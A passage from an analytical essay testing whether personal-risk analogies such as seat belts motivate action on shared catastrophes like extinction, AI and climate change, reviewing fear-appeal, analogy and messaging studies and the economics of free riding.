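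Researchers disagree about how well the evidence supports the model's prediction. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the dispute to at least 1969. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours frightening messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a group that campaigns against drug use, considers them ineffective.

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Reviews usually express the effect of a message as *d*, the difference between the average results with and without the message, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (Sheeran, Harris and Epton, 2014) pooled experiments that had succeeded in making people take a risk more seriously. In those experiments, *d* was 0.31 for people's intentions and 0.23 for their behavior. For vaccination,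 the figures were 0.38 and 0.33.

An effect of 0.23 is small but useful. On a standard conversion, it would raise belt use from 14 percent to about 20 percent. But Sheeran and colleagues left out experiments that failed to change how people saw the risk, because they wanted to know what happens once a person becomes more concerned. Their result does not show how often a message makes people more concerned, and a campaign that leaves most of its audience unconcerned should have a much smaller effect.

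*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a broader review, covering 248 separate samples from 127 papers. Frightening messages had an average effect of *d* = 0.29 on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, and when they recommended a single action rather than a repeated one. But the review found no circumstances in which they backfired, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that fear without efficacy drives people away.

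*Threatening communication*, a re-analysis of earlier reviews, applied a stricter test. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour, and only six qualified. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and higher efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). Six studies are weak evidence for a general rule. The result is also compatible with Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that frightening people rarely does harm, because a message can fail to change behaviour without backfiring. Together, the two reviews suggest that a threat is most useful when people also have something effective to do about it.

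Evidence on behaviour is still scarce. A 2024 review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found 54 articles, 42 of them published since 2020. The messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in tetanus vaccination between people shown a frightening flipchart and people shown one without the fear appeal. A single null result cannot settle whether fear appeals increase vaccination.

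How effective a remedy seems also depends on how people think of it. Slovic and colleagues asked students about a vaccine that would cut their risk of a disease from 20 to 10 percent. When told that the vaccine protected half of those who took it, 40 percent said they would get it. When told that the disease had two equally common strains, and that the vaccine gave complete protection against one and none against the other, 57 percent said they would, though the reduction in risk was the same. People seem to place extra value on feeling that they have eliminated a danger, but most precautions against a global catastrophe can only make it somewhat less likely.

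*The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a review of road-safety research, discusses a theory that emotions guide behaviour largely by giving feedback on past actions. For example, a driver who has a fright while overtaking on a bend learns not to do it again, and the memory of the fright helps him keep to that rule. If the theory is right, a warning about something that has never happened to the listener lacks much of what makes fear effective, which is a further difficulty for warnings about extinction.

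### Law, habit and social pressure

US states began to require seat belt use in the mid-1980s, and today roughly nine in ten front-seat occupants wear one. The laws don't explain all of the increase, because cars, enforcement and public attitudes also changed over those decades, but years of advertising before the laws had achieved very little. Schwalm and Slovic noted that several other countries were already using fines effectively by 1982, but doubted that Americans would accept them.

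A fine for not wearing a seat belt works partly because it adds a risk that is smaller than death but more likely. The chance of dying on one trip is about 1 in 3.5 million, and the chance of meeting a police officer is far higher. Most players in the farm game insured against this kind of smaller, more likely loss. A driver who never thinks about dying on the road may still think about a ticket, which fits Sandman's account of why people first wore seat belts.

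Insurance has a similar history. In 1972 the US Federal Insurance Administrator, George Bernstein, told a Senate subcommittee that most property owners had bought fire insurance only when banks and other lenders demanded it. After too few people bought subsidized flood insurance, the government required it for anyone using federal money to build in flood-prone areas.

Compulsion also has limits, because a rule needs enough public support to survive, even if it doesn't need every driver to care about the risk. American regulators once required carmakers to fit a device that prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Nearly 30 percent of drivers named it among the features they liked least in their new car. Congress abolished that requirement and the one for a continuous buzzer, leaving a reminder that lasted between four and eight seconds.

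Once people buckle up out of habit, they no longer decide on each trip, so it doesn't matter that each trip is very safe. The 1982 announcement was meant to create such a habit through "one big decision" to cover every future journey. But thousands of uneventful trips can weaken a promise made once, whereas fines and disapproving passengers keep up the pressure until the habit forms. Few drivers felt such pressure when belt use was rare. In the 1982 sample, 83 percent of participants thought that fewer than two in five motorists wore a belt regularly.

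### What remains of the third premise

Drivers who didn't wear seat belts in 1980 were still making a mistake. If a belt halves the chance of dying in a crash and a 21-year-old has 55 years left to live, wearing one adds about four minutes to her life expectancy per trip, at the risk Slovic and colleagues estimated. Fastening it takes a few seconds. Their point about limited worry explains why she might not bother, and they thought this was partly rational, but fastening a belt takes so little attention that the excuse is weak.

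So the third premise holds as a claim about what is reasonable. It gives an advocate a consistent standard to appeal to, and some listeners will change their minds when they see that they have ignored a danger of the same size. But an advocate can't assume that listeners are already motivated to act on such risks. Many people do not act on small risks to their own lives, and those who wear a seat belt may be obeying a law or following a habit. An advocate who tells people that they already protect themselves against similar risks is therefore often describing their behaviour correctly but mistaking the reason for it.

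## Does concern about personal risk carry over to a shared one?

Some people take small dangers to their own lives seriously. The fourth premise of the personal-risk analogy is that a shared danger of the same size gives them an equally good reason to act. But someone could accept that logic and still feel no concern, so we need experiments to find out whether the analogy moves people.

An ideal experiment would tell one group the odds of a catastrophe, tell another group the same odds alongside a matching personal danger, then record what everyone did over the next few months. None of the closest experiments does all of this. Some test an analogy but measure only what people think, and others measure worry or willingness to act without an analogy. Most are about climate change, which harms some people much more than others, so their results may not hold for extinction.

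### The planet as a patient

In Behavioral Scientist's *Thinking Appropriately About Climate Change*, Paul Stern objects to politicians who call climate change a "fact". He thinks this invites people to argue about proof and apply the standard of a criminal trial, where the accused is innocent until proven guilty. He prefers to compare scientists to doctors, the planet to a patient with a progressive disease, and the reader to the patient's guardian. Rather than wait for certainty, a guardian asks how confident the doctors are, what will happen without treatment and what the side effects are, and she may want a second opinion. She can start with a mild treatment and raise the dose later.

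*The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding* (Raimi, Stern and Maki, 2017) reports two online experiments that tested the medical analogy on American adults. In June 2015 the researchers gave each participant a passage of about 350 words. One version used the medical analogy, one compared preparing for climate change to protecting a house against flood and fire, one cast the reader as a juror, and a control version used no analogy. Participants then answered factual questions about the causes of climate change and said how far they agreed with statements relevant to deciding what to do about it. Some statements favour action (climate change will get worse if people do nothing) and others count against it (stopping it would disrupt society). The researchers scored the answers as eight separate beliefs. They analysed 353 people, after dropping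 47 who could not say which comparison they had read.

Readers of all three analogies found their passages more helpful than the control group did. The medical version was rated highest, at 0.77 points above the control on a five-point scale. But none of the analogies improved people's knowledge of the causes. The main effect was on conservatives. Those who read the medical version agreed more strongly with five of the eight beliefs, by about half a point each, which brought them closer to liberals, whose answers did not change.

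The results gave little support to Stern's dislike of the courtroom comparison. Conservatives who read it became 0.8 points more convinced that reducing the causes of climate change is important, a larger shift than the medical version produced (0.55). Writers evidently can't rely on their own sense of which comparison will persuade. However, a disproportionate number of people in the courtroom group were excluded for failing the comprehension check, so those who remained may not have been a fair sample.

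In December 2015 the researchers repeated the experiment with 190 people, using only the medical and control passages, and the effect on conservatives almost disappeared. People again found the analogy helpful. This time the researchers also asked participants whether to act quickly or wait until the dangers were certain, and how much they supported nine policies, including a fuel tax and an international treaty. The analogy did not affect any of these answers, but political ideology strongly predicted them.

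Raimi and colleagues suggested that the results might have differed because of warm weather in June or the presidential campaign in December, but chance is a simpler explanation. They calculated that a study needs about 250 people per group to detect an effect of *d* = 0.2 reliably (the standard formula gives nearly 400), and their groups averaged fewer than 100.

In the pooled data from the two experiments, the medical analogy's effect on each of the eight beliefs was below a *d* of 0.2, and the margin of error always included zero. Among conservatives, only one effect was clearly above zero, a *d* of 0.25 on the belief that climate change will get worse without action. Eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time.

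The analogy also made the reader the patient's guardian instead of the patient, so it appealed more to care for a dependant than to fear for oneself. The firmest result is that people found the analogy helpful, but their beliefs barely changed. The experiments therefore can't show whether a more convincing analogy would have changed their policy preferences.

### A sick child and an unsafe bridge

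A shorter comparison might be easier to absorb. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2014), in *How to communicate the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested eight short comparisons in an experiment with 1,104 Americans. They disguised the experiment as an opinion poll by including questions about a film star's surgery and the legal alcohol limit for drivers. Participants estimated, at the start and again at the end, what percentage of climate scientists believe that human-caused climate change is happening.

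In between, everyone outside the control group read that the figure was 97 percent. Some read only that sentence, some saw it with a pie chart, and the rest read it after a question about a more familiar danger. Some of these questions asked whether they would believe the 97 percent of doctors who concluded that their child was sick, or the 97 percent of engineers who concluded that a bridge was unsafe to cross. Others asked whether they would act on the advice, for example by having the child treated.

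The plain sentence raised people's estimates by 17.9 percentage points, the pie chart by 14.4, and the comparisons by 11.9 on average. The control group's estimates did not change. The sick-child and bridge comparisons had similar effects, with simple averages of 12.4 and 11.4 points.

Each comparison included the same sentence as the plain message, so the extra question seems to have reduced the effect by about six points. Memory may explain the difference. When the researchers later asked what figure the message had given, people who had read a comparison answered 83 percent on average, while the plain-text and pie-chart groups answered 88. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that metaphors help more with complicated mechanisms than with simple facts. This is a problem for writers who use a personal danger to convey the size of a risk, since a probability is also a single number they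 want people to remember.

The experiment also shows that people can learn a fact without becoming more concerned. The plain sentence changed estimates of the consensus a great deal, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much their worry changed, or in whether they came to think that people should do more about climate change. With only about 100 people in most groups, the researchers could have missed a small effect.

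### When the danger is one's own

An advocate can also skip the analogy and tell people that the shared danger threatens their own health. Kotcher, Maibach and colleagues tried this in 2017 with 2,254 adults, in *How Americans Respond to Information About Global Warming's Health Impacts*. In the study, 1,853 participants read eight essays of about 150 words each on ways that global warming makes people ill, for example through heat, dirty air, contaminated food and diseases spread by ticks. The other 401 read nothing. Two to three weeks later, 59 percent of participants answered the study's questions again.

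The table gives average answers. The researchers adjusted the later ones for differences in background and, where they could, for people's first answers.

| Question | Readers, before | Readers, right after | Readers, weeks later | Control group, weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about global warming (1 to 4) | 3.01 | 3.11 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Harm to oneself (1 to 4) | 2.80 | 2.94 | 2.89 | 2.80 |
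| Harm to future generations (1 to 4) | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.45 | 3.44 |
| Personal importance of the issue (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.65 | 3.63 |
| Certainty about whether it is good or bad for health (1 to 7) | 5.18 | 5.36 | 5.39 | 5.05 |
| Government should do more (1 to 7) | not asked | not asked | 5.37 | 5.42 |

Right after reading the essays, people were slightly more worried and expected slightly more harm to themselves. The control group did not answer the questions then, so part of the rise could come from the procedure. The readers had just answered a dozen questions about each of eight essays, and nearly all must have understood the purpose. Weeks later, the only significant difference from the control group was that readers felt more certain of their opinion about the effects on health.

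The effects varied by political group. Moderates who had read the essays were still more worried than moderates who had not, by 0.22 points. Readers who called themselves very conservative thought the issue less important than very conservative people in the control group did, by 0.42 points. Kotcher and colleagues made 35 such comparisons, so a few would probably have come out significant by chance, but the result for very conservative readers is a reason to check for backlash.

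People with a chronic illness or disability reacted more strongly right after reading. Their estimate of harm to themselves rose by 0.18 points, compared with 0.10 for everyone else. They also came to see the issue as more important, while everyone else came to see it as slightly less important. Personal vulnerability therefore seems to make a shared danger more engaging, at least briefly.

Participants' views on government action were this experiment's closest test of whether personal concern spreads to a public problem. There was no difference in those views, but by then hardly any of the extra personal concern remained. To settle the question, researchers would have to create a lasting sense of personal danger and then test whether support for public measures increased.

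People also seem to judge risks to society separately from risks to themselves. Before reading anything, participants expected global warming to harm future generations considerably more than themselves. In *The Mass Media and Judgments of Risk* (1984), Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook argued that news coverage tends to change how dangerous people think a problem is for society, but not how much danger they think they are in themselves. Someone can therefore accept every warning about a global danger and still not feel personally threatened. The personal-risk analogy is meant to overcome this separation.

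### Jobs, children and extinction

There is less evidence about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The four researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. Their preprint also recommends a campaign strategy.

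The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On each of 15 screens, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as very important. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

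A ranking of this kind shows which messages people prefer, but not how many people each message would persuade. Picking a message as compelling is also much easier than signing a petition, and the researchers did not record whether anyone went on to sign one. Three messages are a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average, so better-written messages about extinction might have ranked higher.

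Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. They say no one has any experience of extinction by AI. A supporter of the personal-risk analogy could reply that it supplies the missing connection. But a message about jobs describes something that could happen to the reader, whereas an analogy with a car crash only compares an unfamiliar danger to a familiar one. The survey did not isolate the effect of an analogy, so it can't show whether the comparison would be enough.

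People in the researchers' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Making a danger personal may therefore encourage people to look after themselves instead of asking for public measures. Someone who thinks this way about extinction may conclude there is nothing they can do.

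Some people are willing to act on public issues without feeling personally threatened. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and grouped them by attitude. One group, the World Guardians, thought their own jobs were fairly safe from AI but were almost twice as likely as average to worry that it would make life harder for future generations. They were especially likely to vote and sign petitions. Another group, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, worried about AI mainly because of their own jobs, and they joined protests much more often than average.

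The researchers singled out these groups partly for their civic activity, so we can't tell from comparing them which kind of worry leads to action. That activity also wasn't specific to AI. Still, the example of the World Guardians suggests that advocates may not need to present every shared risk as a personal one.

### Sandman's five obstacles

In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, Peter Sandman distinguishes a risk's hazard (the harm it is likely to do) from its "outrage" (how much it upsets people). He imagines one hazard that kills 50 people a year scattered across a country, and another with a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 within a decade. Each kills 50 people a year on average, but people will probably accept the scattered deaths and not the threat to the neighbourhood. On this reasoning, extinction ought to upset people more than car crashes do. Sandman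 gives five reasons why it usually doesn't. He draws them from four decades of consulting, and research by other people supports some of them better than the rest.

Sandman thinks that when fear becomes unbearable, people go into denial and stop acknowledging the danger. Women who are terrified of breast cancer may not check for lumps, and during the Cold War many people underestimated the chance of nuclear war because they could not bear to think about it. A warning that treats such people as indifferent only deepens their denial. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar argument from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death lead people to defend their existing view of the world. They admit that they have no direct evidence of this for AI.

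The experiments provide little evidence that fear leads to denial. In Kotcher and colleagues' study, eight essays on disease and disaster made readers slightly more worried, and Tannenbaum and colleagues' review did not find that frightening messages backfire. The very conservative readers who later thought global warming less important had been the least worried to begin with, so their politics is a better explanation than fear. Denial is also hard to test, because a person who has suppressed a fear and a person who never had it may give the same answers.

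There is better evidence that people feel action on shared risks is futile. Sandman points out that any driver can list ways to avoid a crash, such as slowing down, buying a safer car or staying off the road when drunk drivers are out. Few people could do the same for an asteroid. Many believe that nothing would help, that governments would never do what would help, or that their own contribution would make no difference. This fits the evidence that threats change behaviour mainly when people believe they can do something effective. Whether action on a shared risk is in fact futile is a separate question.

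Sandman's next obstacle is that people don't feel responsible for shared risks. A driver knows that avoiding a crash is her job, but preventing a pandemic seems to be nobody's, and she has enough to do already. The focus groups on AI and jobs fit this well, since people readily accepted responsibility for their own careers but not for policy. But having people imagine that they are responsible does not seem to be enough. Readers of the medical analogy were cast as the planet's guardians, and they were no more willing to support treatment.

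He also argues that people round extremely small probabilities down to zero. They tend to exaggerate the risk of an unlikely disaster they can imagine, but a disaster larger than any they have heard of seems impossible to them, and they associate warnings about it with a man carrying a sign that the end is near. If this is right, it is easier to campaign about a pandemic that kills millions than about one that kills billions.

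For AI, the evidence is mixed. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which both the public and experts consider catastrophe unlikely, but also polls in which about 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. People who had rounded the risk to zero would not say that. Yet the same people rank AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in importance. They seem to regard the danger as real but not urgent. If so, an analogy that only convinces them that the danger is real would add nothing to what they already believe.

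The 1983 television film *The Day After* is a partial counterexample. It showed a nuclear war, which was larger than anything its viewers had experienced, yet Trippenbach and colleagues credit it with affecting both public opinion and policy. They say this was because many millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. By the same reasoning, a future pandemic should now be an easier subject than AI, because most adults remember the last one.

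The last obstacle is that people may dislike the remedy more than the danger. In the 1980s Sandman campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and many in his audience agreed that the arms race might end in catastrophe but feared Soviet domination more. He sees the same pattern in climate politics, where people who enjoy their cars and distrust regulation have a motive to conclude the risk is small, while people who would welcome the remedies anyway readily believe in the risk.

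The climate experiments are consistent with the idea that people doubt a risk because they dislike the remedies. In Raimi and colleagues' work, ideology predicted nearly every belief about climate change, and conservatives were more likely to say that stopping it would disrupt society. But ideology also affects whom people trust and what they read, so these results don't prove that dislike of the remedies comes first.

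Sandman claims that people rarely see a technology as both very useful and very dangerous. The Tech-Positive Urbanites are an exception. They are keen users of AI and more willing than average to let it manage their money, but they are also very worried about AI.

He concludes that people mostly think a risk is serious because they are upset about it, and seldom the other way round. That would make statistics a poor way to motivate people, and he thinks the basic mistake in the 2016 car-crash comparison was expecting better statistics to do so. The experiments partly support his view, since correct information about the scientific consensus changed people's estimates without detectably changing their worry. None of them tested his alternative of making people angrier or more afraid on a large scale.

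Sandman thinks it is very hard to upset people about a familiar danger that doesn't currently bother them, and much easier to extend a fear they already have. For example, pregnant women quickly learned to worry about the Zika virus because they already worried about birth defects. This suggests that a car crash is a poor analogy for a shared risk, because few drivers feel much fear of one. An unsafe flight should work better, since Sandman notes that plane crashes frighten people far more than car crashes do, although driving is deadlier. But Zika causes birth defects, so the women were extending their fear to a new cause of the same harm. An analogy has to extend fear to a different harm, which is probably more difficult.

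### Dividing money among several catastrophes

People who do become motivated must still decide which risks to work on. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked Americans to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to divide among three independent dangers, any of which could end humanity. For each danger, participants learned the chance of disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that chance. The participants' aim was to maximise the chance that none of the disasters happened.

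Let *q* be the chance of surviving a danger if nobody spends anything on it, *a* the improvement from spending the whole budget, and *v* the share of the budget it receives. The chance of surviving all three is

*(q₁ + a₁v₁) × (q₂ + a₂v₂) × (q₃ + a₃v₃)*

We multiply the chances of surviving each danger because a single disaster is enough to end everything. As a result, a small improvement can be worth more than a large one. Suppose that humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one danger and a 40 percent chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance to 9 percent gives a joint chance of 3.6 percent, while raising the second to 80 percent gives only 3.2 percent. The first improvement is worth more because it more than doubles one chance, while the second only doubles the other.

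Elga and colleagues proved that the best division depends on the ratio *q/a*, which is low for a danger that is both severe and responsive to spending. A danger's ratio rises as it receives money. The rule is to fund the danger with the lowest ratio until its ratio reaches the next lowest, then fund both equally, and so on until the money runs out.

In an invented case, humanity has a 20 percent chance of surviving a pandemic, a 50 percent chance of surviving a war and an 80 percent chance of surviving an asteroid. Spending the whole $100 million budget on one of these risks would raise its survival chance by 10, 20 or 10 percentage points respectively. Dividing each chance by its possible gain gives ratios of 2, 2.5 and 8. The pandemic has the lowest ratio, so it gets the first $50 million, which raises its ratio to 2.5. The pandemic and the war then split the remaining $50 million equally,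 and the asteroid gets nothing. This raises the chance of surviving all three from 8 percent to 12.1 percent, compared with 11 percent if the budget were split equally among them.

The 2,072 people who passed the researchers' checks spread the money more evenly than they should have. They correctly gave more to dangers where money did more good, but they gave too little weight to how bad each danger was to begin with. In a simple model of their choices, effectiveness had about 80 percent of the weight it should have had, and the initial chance of survival had only about a quarter. In this respect, participants fit Sandman's account of futility, because they cared more about whether spending would help than about how large the danger was.

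Changing the wording of the task did not help. Two other versions described the chance of avoiding each disaster, and one of them also gave the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance. Choices stayed much the same. Of those given this factor, 59 percent failed an attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions. One of the reported tests could not have found a difference, because it compared the average share per danger, which is always a third. But choices correlated strongly across versions, and a more suitable analysis also found no effect.

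These mistakes may matter less outside the experiment. The task assumed that each extra dollar does as much good as the last. The researchers acknowledge that returns usually diminish in practice, which makes it more sensible to spread money more evenly. Survival chances in the task also varied enormously. If humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving one danger and a 95 percent chance of surviving another, the ratio between those chances is close to one, so a donor loses little by ignoring the difference.

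A personal comparison might make the problem easier to understand, because one person's chances of surviving each risk also multiply. A patient with heart disease and cancer must survive both, and curing the milder illness does her little good if the other is almost certain to kill her. The researchers suggest that a concrete setting might change how people approach the task, but they tested only abstract dangers. Their experiment also gave everyone the money and the goal, so it did not test whether people would give up their own money.

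### Distress and manipulation

Even an effective appeal might be objectionable if it distresses people or makes them think less clearly. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right about reminders of death, a vivid warning of extinction could make listeners more defensive and less open to argument. The researchers suspect that people who work on AI safety misjudge their audience because they were themselves moved by warnings of mortal danger.

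Kotcher and colleagues give the usual reply, the basic public health principle that people should learn about the risks they face so that they can take part in decisions about them. Withholding a serious risk to spare people's feelings would keep them out of those decisions. The reply is strongest when the information is accurate and people can use it. It is weaker when they can do almost nothing about the danger except vote, because the information then distresses them without making them safer.

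The amount of distress such messages cause is uncertain. The essays on health raised worry by a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, and the average effect disappeared within weeks. Sandman has likewise seen in his work that people often overreact briefly to a new danger, then put it into context and calm down. But Kotcher and colleagues measured worry about global warming and did not check for anxiety or lost sleep. The average effect can also be small even if a few people suffer badly, and a single session is very different from years of alarming news.

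Sandman admits he has a financial interest in the question of manipulation, since clients pay him to raise or lower public concern. He thinks choosing words for their effect isn't necessarily wrong, and that companies, campaigners and health agencies all do it. But he calls the opposite view, that only neutral information is ethical, defensible. He adds that changing how people respond to a risk is much harder than it looks. That may reassure someone who worries about the consequences, but an attempt to manipulate people can be wrong even if it fails.

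It is more useful to distinguish appeals that help people judge a risk from appeals that exploit their mistakes. Stern's medical analogy is meant to help people judge, by prompting them to ask about uncertainty, side effects and second opinions. In the December experiment, liberals who read it became slightly more aware that the effects of climate change are uncertain, though the result was borderline.

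Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy is more troubling. They note that people judge how common an event is by how easily they can recall an example, and they recommend vivid stories of present harm from AI, such as the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, "regardless of how common they may be". They hope the resulting laws, on safety testing and independent audits for example, would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The harms are real and the laws might be good, but an audience that overestimates how often such deaths occur has been misled. A personal-risk analogy with accurate numbers is easier to defend, because the listener can check the odds and object that the two dangers differ.

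## Does self-interest give one person a reason to act on a shared risk?

A driver who fastens her seat belt roughly halves her own chance of dying in a crash, whatever other drivers do. Someone who works to prevent extinction lowers her own risk by only the same tiny amount as everyone else's.

The 23-year-old who calculated that AI was his most likely cause of an early death asked whether his numbers justified working on AI risk "from a purely selfish perspective". He answered "Probably not", because the "effect any one person can have on the issue is tiny". The fifth premise of the personal-risk analogy is that a person can do something that lowers the shared risk enough to be worth doing. If he is right, that premise is false for anyone who counts only their own safety.

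### Public goods and free riding

In economics, a pure public good is something nobody can be kept from using, and one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of national defence, which protects everyone in a city if it protects anyone. Preventing extinction fits the definition even better, since we can't save humanity and leave out the people who didn't help.

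A free rider enjoys such a benefit without contributing to it. If other people have contributed too little, her own contribution won't make up the difference, and if they have contributed enough, she gets the benefit anyway. David Hume described the problem in the eighteenth century. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that the project will fail if he drops out. A thousand can hardly manage it, since each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

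The economist Mancur Olson turned this observation into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests", in a passage quoted by the political economist Elinor Ostrom. Many political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it. Olson made exceptions for very small groups and for groups with "coercion or some other special device" to make members contribute.

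A small group can succeed because one member may gain enough to pay for the whole project herself. Other groups often rely on a private benefit for contributors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, offers its members outdoor trips, and early trade unions offered cheap insurance. A salary works the same way. Someone with a well-paid job in pandemic prevention has a selfish reason to turn up, but that reason doesn't depend on the size of the risk, because she would have it even if the work were useless.

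### One contributor among ten thousand

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that a programme of 10,000 people lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Everyone alive then has a risk of death that is lower by 1,000 micromorts. If all the contributors matter equally, each of them lowers the chance of extinction by

*0.001 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0000001*

or one ten-millionth, which is 0.1 micromorts.

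Economists put a price on this using the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one death prevented. At $10 million, a round number close to those that US agencies use, avoiding one micromort is worth $10, so the contributor's work is worth about $1 to her as protection for herself. Wearing a seat belt on a single car trip would protect her slightly more, at the road risk that Slovic and colleagues estimated in 1978.

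The same work has a much larger expected benefit when everyone's lives are counted. Reducing the chance that eight billion people die by one in ten million averts 800 deaths in expectation. The self-interested calculation uses the same small probability but counts fewer lives.

The equal share is an average, though, and a person's actual effect may differ from it. Half of the programme's success might depend on 100 leading people, or the programme might work only if enough people join. The table gives the results for one contributor.

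| Her position | Reduction in her own risk | Value to her | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 matter equally | 0.1 micromorts | $1 | 800 |
| One of 100 people who account for half the effect | 5 micromorts | $50 | 40,000 |
| One of the other 9,900 | 0.05 micromorts | 50 cents | 400 |
| The programme needs 10,000 people and has exactly 9,999 others | 1,000 micromorts | $10,000 | 8 million |
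| It needs 10,000 people and has at least 10,000 others | none | nothing | none |

She has a selfish reason to make a serious sacrifice only in the fourth row, but she would rarely know that she was in it. Suppose that the number of other volunteers is equally likely to be any whole number from 5,000 to 14,999. Her chance of bringing the total to exactly 10,000 is 1 in 10,000, and multiplying that by 0.001 gives one ten-millionth again. A threshold therefore need not change the expected result, though the result changes a good deal if she knows more about how many others will join. If she is sure that at least 12,000 will, for example, her contribution achieves nothing.

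Returns can also diminish. If the programme's effect grows with the square root of the number of people in it, the last person to join adds half the average contribution per person. She averts about 400 expected deaths and gains about 50 cents' worth of safety for herself.

The equal share also ignores what would happen without her. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Derek Parfit (1984) criticised the "share-of-the-total" view, which credits each person with a fixed fraction of what a group achieves. He imagined a hundred miners trapped by rising water (the case is retold in Philosophy Now). It takes the weight of four people on a platform to raise a lift and save them. I could be one of the four, or I could save ten other people elsewhere by myself, and a fifth person would take my place on the platform. On the share-of-the-total view, I should stand on the platform, because my share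 of the miners is 25, which is more than ten. But 110 people would live if I went elsewhere, compared with a hundred if I stood on the platform.

Someone who takes a job in the invented programme may likewise displace an applicant who would have done it almost as well. She then prevents only the deaths that the other applicant would not have prevented, which could be a small fraction of 800.

Olson's theory allows one member of a small group to escape the problem, but even a very rich person would need a reason other than her own safety to fund this programme. If each of the 10,000 people costs $100,000 a year, the programme costs $1 billion a year. A donor who would pay $1,000 to avoid a single micromort, a hundred times the usual rate, should pay at most $1 million for the 1,000 micromorts it removes from her own risk.

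### The same gap in public health

Doctors also ask people to take precautions that will probably do nothing for them. A measure that does a great deal for a population may offer little to each person who takes part, which the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called the prevention paradox. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), he estimated that about one in 50 men who ate differently every day for 40 years to lower their cholesterol would avoid a heart attack by the age of 55, and the other 49 might get no benefit.

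Rose concluded that health warnings were an inherently weak motive, because most people act for substantial, immediate rewards. He thought self-esteem and the approval of others were much stronger motives. This fits the history of seat belts, where fines and social pressure seem to have influenced drivers more than knowing the odds did.

The paradox is a partial precedent for work on shared risks because it shows that a precaution can be well worth recommending even though hardly anyone who takes it will benefit. But a man who changes his diet keeps the whole benefit. A 1 in 50 chance of avoiding a heart attack is worth something to him, and he gets it whether or not his neighbours eat butter, so he has no opportunity to free ride. The contributor in the invented example gets one ten-millionth of the benefit of her contribution, and would get nearly all of the programme's protection if she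 contributed nothing.

Vaccination against a contagious disease falls in between, because it protects both the person who gets the vaccine and the people she would otherwise have infected. Once nearly everyone else is vaccinated, her own risk of infection may be so low that she has little selfish reason to get the vaccine. Many places deal with this by requiring vaccination for school, which is one of Olson's special devices.

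### Family, friends and strangers

Few people care only about their own survival, and a global catastrophe also threatens everyone they love. If the contributor values the lives of ten relatives and close friends as highly as her own, her work is worth $11 to her instead of $1. If she also values the lives of 100 other friends half as highly, it is worth $61. This increase may matter a good deal emotionally, but $61 wouldn't compensate most people in rich countries for a day of unpaid work.

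Strangers make the difference because there are so many of them. If she gives each stranger's life a fraction *w* of the weight of her own, the value of her work to her is about

*$1 × 8 billion × w*

This reaches $10,000 if *w* is just 1 in 800,000. Giving up $1 million of income over a career would require a *w* of at least 1 in 8,000. Many people who would call themselves fairly selfish care more about strangers than that, at least when they think about it. The calculation assumes that her contribution averts 800 expected deaths, but it leaves a large margin for error.

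Political scientists have long faced a version of this problem with elections. One vote almost never decides a national election, so a selfish citizen should stay at home unless she enjoys voting. Tens of millions vote anyway. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan proposed that they do so partly because they care about their fellow citizens. If *p* is the chance that one vote decides the election, *N* the population, *b* the average benefit per person of the better candidate winning, *w* the weight that the voter gives to each other person and *c* the cost of voting, the expected net value of a vote is roughly

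*p × (b + wNb) − c*

As the electorate grows, the chance *p* falls roughly in proportion, so the selfish part, *pb*, shrinks towards zero. The social part, *pwNb*, stays roughly constant because the larger population *N* offsets the smaller *p*.

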